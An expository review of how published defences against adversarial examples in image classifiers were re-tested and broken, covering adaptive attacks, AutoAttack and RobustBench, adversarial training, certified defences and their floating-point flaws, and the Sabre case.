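The gradient attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps, but when Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400, the loss jumped up and down and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the model's output close to an ordinary image. Within a change of 0.1% to the input, the output stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed roughly constant again. A gradient gives only the slope of the current plateau, so it cannot be used to predict the next jump.

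Their successful attack estimated the slope over a wider region. At every step they nudged the image in 20,000 random ways, with noise of typical size 8/255, and used the resulting losses to work out which direction raised the loss on average. A standard form of this estimate uses $n$ pairs of opposite nudges $v_j$ and $-v_j$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{2n\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[L(x+v_j)-L(x-v_j)\big]\,v_j$$

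If a nudge raises the loss more than its opposite does, it pulls the estimate in its own direction. Over thousands of nudges the jumps average out into a usable slope. (The formula printed in the paper averages backpropagated gradients, which does not match the finite differences described in its text.)

A hundred steps of PGD with this estimate cut the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 0.16%, from the 50.0% that Tramèr and colleagues report as the original claim. The model without adversarial training fell from 13.1% to 0%. The attack takes a lot of computation, about two million evaluations of the model per image, but the idea is simple and was already well known. Adding k-winners-take-all had removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training gives on its own.

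### ME-Net

In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed deleting pixels at random and filling the gaps by matrix estimation, which recovers a table of numbers from a noisy, incomplete copy. Recovery works if the table has low rank, meaning that every row is roughly a mixture of a few basic rows. Small photographs usually have low rank. About 90% of CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels square, had an approximate rank below 5. Yang's team expected the deletion to break up the fine pattern of an adversarial change and the reconstruction to restore the broad shapes that people use to recognise objects.

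They attacked ME-Net with 1,000 steps of PGD, using BPDA to get past the reconstruction. ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy on its own and 52.8% when combined with adversarial training, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. They also designed two adaptive attacks. One computed the change on the reconstructed image instead of the original, and the other confined the change to the image's broad structure. Both were weaker than the BPDA attack they were meant to improve on, leaving the adversarially trained model with 62.5% and 74.7% accuracy.

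BPDA dealt with the reconstruction step, but ME-Net also deleted pixels at random, so each gradient was right for only one choice of deleted pixels. Running the attack with more steps or more restarts does not fix this. Athalye's team had needed both BPDA and EoT to defeat a similar 2018 defence by Guo and colleagues, but Yang and colleagues used only BPDA.

Tramèr and colleagues first re-ran the original attack and measured 35% accuracy without adversarial training and 50% with it, close to the published figures. They then averaged 40 gradients at each step, each with a different set of deleted pixels, and accuracy fell to 15% and 32% respectively. The combination was again worse than adversarial training alone, which keeps over 40% accuracy on the same type of network. This was probably because the designers had trained the model on examples from an attack that did not work well, the same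 problem that had weakened thermometer encoding.

These tests used a fast method of matrix estimation. The headline 52.8% came from a slower method, which the team did not re-test because adversarial training with it would have taken about ten years of processor time. The choice of method probably matters little, since Yang's team had reported 51.9% for the fast one.

Training on damaged and repaired images apparently did make ME-Net somewhat robust, as its designers had hoped, though much less than they reported. When the team removed the preprocessing and attacked the bare classifier, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary classifier falls to zero.

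### A detector that adds noise

*The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 paper by Kevin Roth, Yannic Kilcher and Thomas Hofmann, proposed a way of detecting adversarial examples by adding random noise to the input. If $y$ is the class that the model predicts for an image and $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, then $y$ leads class $i$ by

$$m_i(x) = z_y(x) - z_i(x).$$

The detector measures how much of this lead disappears, on average, when it adds noise $\eta$:

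$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[m_i(x+\eta)\big]$$

Roth's team assumed that the predicted class keeps its lead over other classes when noise is added to an ordinary image, but loses it when noise is added to an adversarial one. Their detector rejects an image if the drop in this lead exceeds a threshold for any class. They claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255.

Standard attacks do produce images with this weakness, for two opposite reasons. PGD keeps raising the loss after it has fooled the model, so the wrong class ends up with an abnormally large lead, which noise can shrink a lot. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise moves the image back across it. Roth's team had tested PGD with EoT to account for the randomness. But EoT only makes the wrong answer hold up better under noise.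 The lead was still abnormally large to begin with, so the detector still flagged the images.

The attacker needs an image with an ordinary lead, and there is a direct way to get one. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and adjusted the attacked image $x'$ until its logits matched:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. Adding EoT to this objective reduced detection to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary images. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently found nearly the same attack. Unlike ME-Net's evaluation, this defence's evaluation had included EoT, but used it with the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues therefore warned against copying earlier adaptive attacks as templates.

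### Errors in the other tests

Some of the other attacks were optimised for something other than actual success. One defence had a separate detector for each class and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class did. Its designers tested it by trying to fool all the detectors at once. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class the model ends up predicting, so their attack wasted most of the change it was allowed to make to the image. Tramèr's team had at first expected this defence to survive because it was simple and its evaluation looked sound. Targeting each wrong class in turn cut the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

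Mixup inference, another of the thirteen, averages the model's answers over random blends of the input with other images. Its designers attacked it by generating several adversarial images with ordinary PGD and averaging them, but when the individual images fail to fool the model, their average usually fails too. Averaging the gradients at each step instead lowered accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the model without the defence.

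An ensemble of deliberately diverse networks was first tested with an attack that stopped too early. The attack ran PGD for 10 steps, each a tenth of the bound long, so a pixel that started at its original value could reach the edge of the permitted range only if all ten steps pushed it the same way. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running for 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three restarts cut it to 7%. A newer attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, fooled the ensemble on the remaining images.

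Two papers contained results that should have alerted the defences' designers and reviewers to faulty evaluations. A detector for altered speech recordings sometimes withstood an attacker with no limit on the distortion, which was one of the 2018 warning signs. An ensemble based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at a max-norm bound of 0.5. At that bound an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The designers had cited the graph containing this result as evidence that they were not relying on gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the bound grew.

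Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen groups of designers before publishing and offered them code or adversarial images to check. Twelve groups confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. These results are better supported than those of most re-tests, because the designers were best placed to find a mistake and had the most reason to look for one.

### AutoAttack

Hand-building an attack for every new defence takes skill and time, and the designers were evidently not doing it reliably. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took a different approach. They combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which anyone can run on a classifier without making any choices:

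- **APGD with the usual loss.** Auto-PGD, or APGD, is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the bound. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- **APGD with a new loss**, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
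- **FAB**, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- **Square Attack**, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

The new loss removes the weakness that had made defensive distillation look secure. For an image that the model still classifies correctly, its basic form is

$$-\frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

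where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three largest logits in descending order. With logits of 10, 8 and 2 and the first class correct, the loss is $-2/8 = -0.25$. If a designer multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is $-200/800$, still −0.25, whereas the usual loss would have a gradient that rounds to zero. One of the models that Croce and Hein tested shows how much this matters. It classified 93.5% of unaltered images correctly and 89.5% under APGD with the usual loss. With the new loss, accuracy was 0%.

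AutoAttack has settings, such as the three-quarters rule, but its designers fixed them once and used the same values for every model and dataset. This removes a common source of error, because the designer of a defence cannot pick a bad step size or stop the attack too early. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without randomness, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported result, which the model's designers had obtained using 180 restarts. Croce and Hein added EoT for randomised defences, and all nine results were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

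The median drop among the 49 models, calculated from the published results, was about 4 points. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review, describes drops of more than 10 points "in most cases", which the counts do not support. Many of these models used some form of adversarial training, and their designers had only somewhat overstated how well it worked. The sample is broader than the thirteen defences, although it excludes those whose designers did not reply or could not supply a model or code. It therefore gives a better idea of ordinary practice around 2020, when nearly all evaluations overestimated robustness, usually by a little, and roughly a quarter of the defences collapsed.

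The large drops also changed the ranking. One model fell from a claimed accuracy of 66.9% to 26.9%, which put it below the model from Mądry's group, which went from 47.0% to 44.0%.

### RobustBench and the limits of a fixed test

The same approach made a public ranking possible. The older robust-ml catalogue relied on volunteers to submit re-tests, and too few did. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) launched a leaderboard whose maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. Designers must supply a public paper and the trained model, and the maintainers mark an entry as unverified until the model arrives. They exclude defences with obfuscated gradients, partly because no standard test works reliably on them. A 2021 version of the paper counted more than 120 evaluations, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised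 benchmark in the field.

AutoAttack and the team of four attacked some of the same defences, so their results show how a fixed test compares with attacks built by hand. The bound in the table is about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01 for the hand-built attack and 0.02 for AutoAttack.

| Defence | Claimed | Hand-built attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50–52% | 0.16% | 18.5% |
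| ME-Net | 41% | 15% | 18% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52–53% | 32% | 26% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% at 0.01, 30% at 0.02 | 0% | 0% |
| A new training loss (*Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy*) | 31% | under 0.5% | 0% |

AutoAttack did well here, and was more effective than the experts' attack on the adversarially trained ME-Net, though the two teams may have tested different versions. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that AutoAttack had only partly succeeded on two of four defences that both teams tested and that they themselves broke completely. Croce and Hein's published figures clearly support this only for k-winners-take-all.

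On that model, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had done far better than the three gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues recognised this as a warning sign and ran Square Attack again with 30 random restarts, which lowered accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. They then added a check to AutoAttack, which now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so that outside researchers can correct an entry with an adaptive attack.

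Croce and Hein had presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Tramèr's team went further and argued that no automated tool could ever be enough, because someone can always build a weak defence that stops any given attack. A designer who keeps adjusting a model until AutoAttack fails may build such a defence unintentionally. AutoAttack also cannot be run directly on detectors, which made up several of the thirteen defences.

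Later defences have confirmed the warning. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes models with extra "dummy" classes that act as decoys. AutoAttack targets any class other than the correct one, so it stops at a dummy class. This does the defender no harm, so the measured robustness is misleading. AutoAttack also badly overestimated the robustness of a self-ensemble defence from 2024.

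## Adversarial training and certified defences, which held up better

Adversarial training and certified defences have lost little under re-testing. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that defences tested only by experiment, except those based on adversarial training, "all end up broken without exception". The claim is sweeping, but the team includes Carlini, Tramèr and both designers of AutoAttack, who did many of the re-tests.

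### Putting the attack inside the training loop

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10 the team repeated three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the bound.
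2. Run seven steps of PGD, each of 2/255, against the model's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies the third step for smooth functions if the attack finds the true maximum. Neural networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the team relied on seeing the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

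Adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop, so the model faces a new attack after every change to its weights. Generating adversarial images once and reusing them throughout training would take less computation. But the model could then learn to classify those images while new adversarial examples appeared elsewhere within the bound, where training would never include them.

Training on PGD examples leaves less room for gradient masking but does not rule it out, because the training loss can also fall when PGD becomes worse at finding the model's weaknesses. A small distortion of the loss around each image may be enough to stop a one-step attack by masking, but stopping a seven-step attack that starts from a new random point each time is harder. When Mądry's team trained on FGSM examples at the full bound, the network overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces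 and had no robustness against PGD.

Adversarial training with seven attack steps per update takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. It also reduced one network's accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Small networks sometimes learned nothing useful from PGD examples and gave every image the same label.

### Nine years of re-tests

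Mądry and colleagues first reported 45.8% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, under 20-step PGD. A page for the group's public attack contest, *cifar10 challenge*, lists 47.04% in December 2017, the figure Croce and Hein later used as the reported result. In their re-test, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy to 44.04%, a loss of 1.8 or 3.0 points depending on the starting figure. The two teams may not have tested the same network, since accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3% in the original paper and 87.14% in the re-test.

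On RobustBench, the lowest accuracy that anyone had found for Mądry's model was still 44.04% in April 2026. The best entry had reached 73.71%. These entries show how the record rose:

| Year published | Training images beyond CIFAR-10's own | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry's group) | none | 44.04% |
| 2019 (TRADES) | none | 53.08% |
| 2019 | unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | more photographs | 65.87% |
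| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% |

That is a gain of about 30 points in six years, and much of it came with larger networks and far more data. The 300 million synthetic images are 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Barely visible changes still cause errors on more than a quarter of the test images, even though the task has only ten classes. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, the best RobustBench entry scores 42.67%.

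The leaderboard has also not changed since 2024. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* took from it in 2026 all date from 2018 to 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 model in first place.

Other attacks have pushed accuracy more than one point below the AutoAttack figure for only four of the 98 models. All four contain an unusual component, and one is the k-winners-take-all network. Two others use MeanSparse, an operator added after adversarial training that flattens small variations in the network's internal signals. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to raise the best model's accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, and another's from 71.07% to 72.08%. An attack using BPDA cut these figures to 73.10% and 68.94%, both below those of the original models. The fourth adds a component based on differential equations to a model with 66.56% robust accuracy.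 The modified model's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% on attack images computed on the original model. In these three cases, the robustness that remained came from adversarial training.

For most ordinary adversarially trained models, the lowest known accuracy under attack is exactly the one AutoAttack found. Perhaps few people have tried stronger attacks, but those who did lowered the accuracy very little. A newer attack lowered the top CIFAR-100 entry's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is one image out of 10,000.

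A defence is not reliable just because it is called "adversarial training". Croce and Hein also tested *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, which alters the labels as well as the images, and feature scattering, which generates its training examples from the network's internal features. The first fell from a claimed 58.6% to 29.35% and the second from 60.6% to 36.64%. Their claimed scores were much higher than that of Mądry's model, but both scored lower than it when retested.

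### Masking that appears during training

Researchers have kept looking for versions of adversarial training that need less compute, usually by training against a one-step attack. These can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to PGD during training but still does well against the one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and the models averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step method that needed several times as much compute did better in that comparison.

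Even multi-step training can produce masking. TRADES, a widely used variant from 2019, replaces the loss on attacked images with two terms:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the model's probabilities before and after the attack, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), and $\beta$ sets this term's weight. On CIFAR-10, the published TRADES model's robust accuracy fell only from 56.43% to 53.08% under AutoAttack.

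Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the method repeatedly on CIFAR-100 and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 256 images, two runs with identical settings gave these accuracies:

| Attack | Regular run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
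| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| 10-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack alone | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The masked model looks better on both measures that a designer would usually watch during training. A designer choosing among several models by PGD score would probably keep it, although it is half as robust. Square Attack finds far more failures than PGD does, which is one of the 2018 warning signs.

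Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With batches of 256, all ten runs were masked at $\beta = 1$, seven at $\beta = 3$ and none at $\beta = 6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made masking more common. Some runs recovered without intervention.

They explain that TRADES compares the model's outputs on attacked images with its outputs on unaltered ones, instead of with the correct label. The model can keep the two sets of outputs close by becoming stable, or by making the loss so jagged that the training attack cannot separate them. In one masked run, accuracy on attacked training images briefly exceeded accuracy on unaltered ones, so the attack was helping the model. To fix this, the team monitored whether the attack was still converging and added random noise to the training images when it was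 not.

These results do not undermine the leading TRADES models. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which supplied several high entries on the leaderboard, got its best CIFAR-10 results with $\beta = 5$ and batches of 1,024 or 2,048, far from the settings that caused masking. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which would have lowered these models' scores if they had this form of masking.

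### Changes the model did not train on

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Mądry's MNIST model held up well against changes of up to 0.3, the bound used in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. An attacker might also rotate a picture slightly, shift its colours or bend its lines, and these changes need not stay within a max-norm bound.

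Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Besides the usual norm-bounded attacks, they included colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, elastic distortions and changes to the information in a JPEG file. Some attacks are harder than others, so the team compared each model with a specialist, a modest network trained on that one attack:

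$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of the model under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the specialist under the attack}}$$

The highest average score across the 180 attacks was 67.76, but the best score on a model's worst attack was 3.30, so even the leading model kept only about a thirtieth of the specialist's accuracy on that attack. In the worst case, all 16 models did worse than random guessing. Elastic distortions and pixel displacements were generally the hardest to defend against.

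The worst-case test is severe, since a single failure at one of 180 settings decides the score and no model had trained on all of the attacks, but an attacker can choose that setting. In the team's experiments, training for longer raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. Adding a million synthetic images improved the average but left the worst case about the same. Better leaderboard scores against one type of change may therefore give little protection against an attacker who uses another. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, call robustness to altered images "still largely unsolved" for the vision-language models that companies now deploy.

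### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated bound can alter the model's answer on a particular input. It covers attacks nobody has invented yet, because it does not depend on running any attack.

A program called a verifier can certify a prediction by tracking the range of values each neuron could take under attack. Suppose a neuron computes $2a - b$, and the attacker can move $a$ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this for every layer. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, the attacker cannot change the prediction. The ranges are often too wide, because the method allows combinations of values that no real image would produce. An image can therefore fail certification even when no adversarial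 example exists.

A proof gives a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model with 32.24% proved and 32.64% under AutoAttack, which leaves only 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. However, its accuracy on unaltered images is just 44.73%, so the proof comes with a large loss of ordinary accuracy. The loss is much smaller on MNIST, where Croce and Hein found that a model trained for certification was also the most robust one they tested, with 93.32% proved and 93.96% under AutoAttack. Its designers had reported 96.38% under a weaker attack, so the re-test lowered that figure but left the proved one unchanged.

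Randomised smoothing produces certificates for much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version. The defence makes many noisy copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class has at most $p_B$, then the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

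$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.64$.

The formula works because changing an image only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the centre moves by a distance $d$, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, and the probability of the top class cannot fall below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, this lower bound falls to one half at $d = 0.64$, so the top class must remain the most probable for any smaller change.

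A radius of 0.64 is small. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, it guarantees protection against max-norm changes only up to just under 3/255. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly, so the defence estimates it from samples, which gives the certificate a small, chosen probability of being wrong. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, a 99.9% confidence bound would limit the radius to about 1.9 at this noise level. Running the classifier so many times also makes smoothing slow.

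### Proofs that rounding can break

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In double-precision arithmetic, $10^{17} + 1 - 10^{17}$ comes out as 0, because the computer rounds away the 1 in the first sum. If it subtracts the large numbers first, the answer is 1. A verifier that adds numbers in a different order from the network can therefore prove something about a slightly different function from the one the network computes.

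Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images on which rounding errors mattered, and found adversarial examples inside bounds that a verifier had declared safe. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks to exploit rounding. They could hide a backdoor, a pattern that makes the network give a wrong answer, without the verifier detecting it. In a network that was not designed this way, rounding should matter only when an image is very close to the edge of what the verifier can prove, so the danger is greater when the network comes from a supplier the user does not trust.

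Rounding can also invalidate a smoothing certificate, because the proof assumes that noise hides a pixel's original value. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. Adding noise of 0.0123 to a pixel at 0 would give 0.0123. A pixel at 1 could never reach that value, because it would need noise of −0.9877, which has four digits. The nearest available noise values, −0.988 and −0.987, would give 0.012 and 0.013. The last digits of a noisy pixel can therefore reveal its original value, and a classifier that depends on those digits can behave in ways that the proof rules out.

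Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, built an example in which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. They used the same weakness to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their corrected method is nearly as fast as the flawed one on images with a fixed set of pixel values. It gave very similar certificates for the ordinary classifiers they tested, so the published figures for such models were probably close to right.

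Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a collection of test networks with planted adversarial examples, which exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

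## Sabre, a 2024 defence whose test code had bugs

Most bugs in attack code weaken the attack and make the defence look stronger, so the defence's designer has little reason to look for them. Sabre is an unusually well-documented example. It appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the top conferences in computer security. Diallo and Patras (2024) designed it to remove adversarial changes by filtering an input's frequencies and reconstructing the input before passing it to an ordinary classifier. They claimed it was three times as robust as the state of the art.

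In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0% by correcting one line of the designers' code. The designers, Diallo and Patras, responded with three more releases of the code, and Carlini broke each one with another small change.

### Impossible figures in the paper

A careful reader could have found the problem without running anything. Diallo and Patras plotted Sabre's accuracy on MNIST against the perturbation bound, and the plot went up to a bound of 0.5. Pixels on MNIST run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let $g$ be a plain grey picture in which every pixel is 0.5. No pixel of any image $x$ can be further than 0.5 from that value, so

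$$\|x-g\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5$$

An attacker with this bound can therefore replace every test image with the same grey picture. The classifier's answer then cannot depend on the original digit. If it answers "4" every time, it is right only about the 4s, so its accuracy is 10% when the ten digits are equally common.

The exact ceiling is 11.35%, because MNIST's test set is slightly unbalanced and its most common digit, 1, makes up that share of the images. A defence that makes random choices cannot beat this on average either, because its answers are also unrelated to the original digit.

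*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* gives Sabre's reported accuracy at this bound as about 92.66%, while Carlini put it at over 60% in a blog post. Both figures are more than five times the ceiling.

At a bound of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. A person could not recognise the image either, so no defence needs to work at this bound, but it is a useful test of the attacks. The classifier can give the grey square only one label, which is wrong for nearly nine images in ten, so the square is an adversarial example for each of those images. The attacks in the paper failed on most of them. Their failure to find adversarial examples at smaller bounds was therefore very weak evidence that there were none.

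The paper also reported that Sabre was more accurate under attack than without one. In one set of results, accuracy was 83% on unaltered inputs and 94% on attacked ones. But an attacker is allowed to leave an input unchanged, and so can succeed on any input the model already gets wrong. True robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered inputs, which here was 83%.

Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre's accuracy had risen because it removes noise from its inputs. This could explain the 94%, but it does not make that figure a measure of robustness. Carlini answered that, if they were right, the attacks they had used were weaker than an "attack" that returns every input unchanged.

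### First release: a wrapper that hid the gradient

The cause was a misuse of BPDA, which supplies a substitute gradient for a step that has no useful gradient of its own. Sabre's test code wrapped the whole filtering and reconstruction stage in BPDA, even though that stage already had a gradient that an attacker could use. As a result, the attack treated the stage as if it left the image unchanged.

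Pretending that a step changes nothing works only if the step changes little. A filter can change its input far too much for this, as an invented example with two pixels shows. Suppose the filter replaces both pixels with their average, and the classifier's loss has a slope of 3 for the first filtered pixel and −1 for the second.

- With the BPDA wrapper, the attacker applies these slopes directly to the original pixels. The first goes up by $\epsilon$ and the second goes down by $\epsilon$. Their average stays the same, so the classifier's input has not changed at all.
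- With the true gradient, the attacker takes into account that each original pixel contributes half of both filtered ones. The slope for each is $(3-1)/2 = 1$, so both go up by $\epsilon$. The average rises by $\epsilon$ and the loss rises by $2\epsilon$.

The wrapper made the attack use up its allowed perturbation on changes that the filter then removed, so the filter would have seemed to a designer to be working. When Carlini deleted the wrapper from that one line, the attack followed the real gradient and accuracy fell to 0%.

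This result is harder to dispute than one from a test on a reconstruction of the defence, because Carlini ran the designers' code with only one line changed. He published the change, so anyone with the original code could repeat the test.

### Second release: a slope with the wrong sign

Diallo and Patras said that the first release had been incomplete and published a new one. It contained a step that their paper had not described, which rounded the pixel values. Ordinary rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the code used a "differentiable" version. Apart from scaling, it has the form

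$$q(x) = r(x) - c\,x$$

where $r(x)$ is the rounded value and $c$ is a small positive number that the code calls an error coefficient. Between one jump and the next, $r(x)$ is constant and contributes nothing to the slope. That leaves

$$q'(x) = -c$$

The output of this function rises in jumps as the pixel gets brighter, but its computed slope is always negative. Backpropagation through this step multiplies every pixel's gradient by $-c$, which reverses its sign. PGD uses only the sign, so even though $c$ is small, the attack takes steps of the normal size in the wrong direction, lowering the loss and making the image easier to classify.

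The one-pixel classifier that illustrated BPDA earlier shows the effect. It rounds its input to the nearest tenth and answers "cat" if the result is above 0.45. The pixel starts at 0.42, and the attacker must raise it to get "cat". With plain rounding, the attack would leave the pixel at 0.42. But if $c$ is 0.01, the gradient becomes $10 \times (-0.01) = -0.1$, and the attacker moves the pixel down, away from the adversarial example at 0.46.

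BPDA was appropriate for this step, but the new code did not use it. Carlini wrapped the rounding line in the same BPDA wrapper that he had removed from the first release. The code still rounded values on the forward pass, but the attack treated the slope of the rounding as 1 on the backward pass. Robust accuracy dropped below baseline levels.

The published line of code also rounds more coarsely for larger bounds. It rounds to a whole number when the bound is 0.08 or more, and to one decimal place when it is smaller. The effects on the two image datasets are very different.

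On MNIST, with the usual bound of 0.3, Sabre rounds every pixel to pure black or pure white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one of these, so a change of 0.3 cannot carry them past the midpoint, and rounding undoes it. An attacker can flip only the pixels between about 0.2 and 0.8, which are mostly at the edges of the pen strokes. Some robustness on MNIST would therefore be real, but it would come from turning the picture into black and white, not from filtering frequencies.

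On CIFAR-10, where the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), Sabre rounds values to the nearest tenth. If the values were spread evenly, about 63% would be close enough to a rounding threshold for the attacker to push them across it. Each value that crosses moves by 0.1, more than three times the attacker's limit, so rounding can enlarge an adversarial change as easily as erase it. When Carlini shared his second attack, Diallo and Patras replied that the fix was still incomplete and needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10.

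### Third and fourth releases

They did not at first say what that adjustment was. Carlini wrote to them six times over six weeks asking for code, a description, or the place in the paper that explained it. He then asked the conference's program chairs for help, but still got no new information. He published his paper and the blog post on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference.

The third release, on 27 May, came with a patch of about 300 lines. The code contained a line that converted continuous values into discrete ones. This conversion had a slope of zero, so the gradient attack had no direction to follow and the defence appeared to have an accuracy of 90%. Carlini skipped the line while generating the adversarial images, and accuracy fell to 0%, although leaving a step out of both the forward and backward passes can make an attack fail, as it did for thermometer encoding.

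The final version of Carlini's paper, dated 1 July 2024, also covers a fourth release. He reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%. Stepping against a correct gradient lowers the loss and helps the classifier, so the reversed attack could succeed only because the computed gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. The second release had the same fault. An accuracy of 4% is well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so little of the claimed protection remained.

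Nothing in this sequence suggests that anyone meant to hide the gradient. A zero or reversed gradient stops an attack immediately, so a designer who keeps whatever stops the attack can easily end up with one.

### The designers' replies

Carlini's paper includes the designers' replies and his answers to them. Besides making the point about noise, the designers explained what they had meant by an "adaptive" attack, which attacker their threat model assumed, and what BPDA was for.

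The word "adaptive" is easy to misunderstand, since APGD adapts its step size but not its approach to a particular defence. Although a disagreement over the word can excuse a paper's wording, it doesn't make the measurement valid. The most obvious attack to try against a filter is one that follows the filter's actual gradient, and the designers could have run it by changing one line of their own code.

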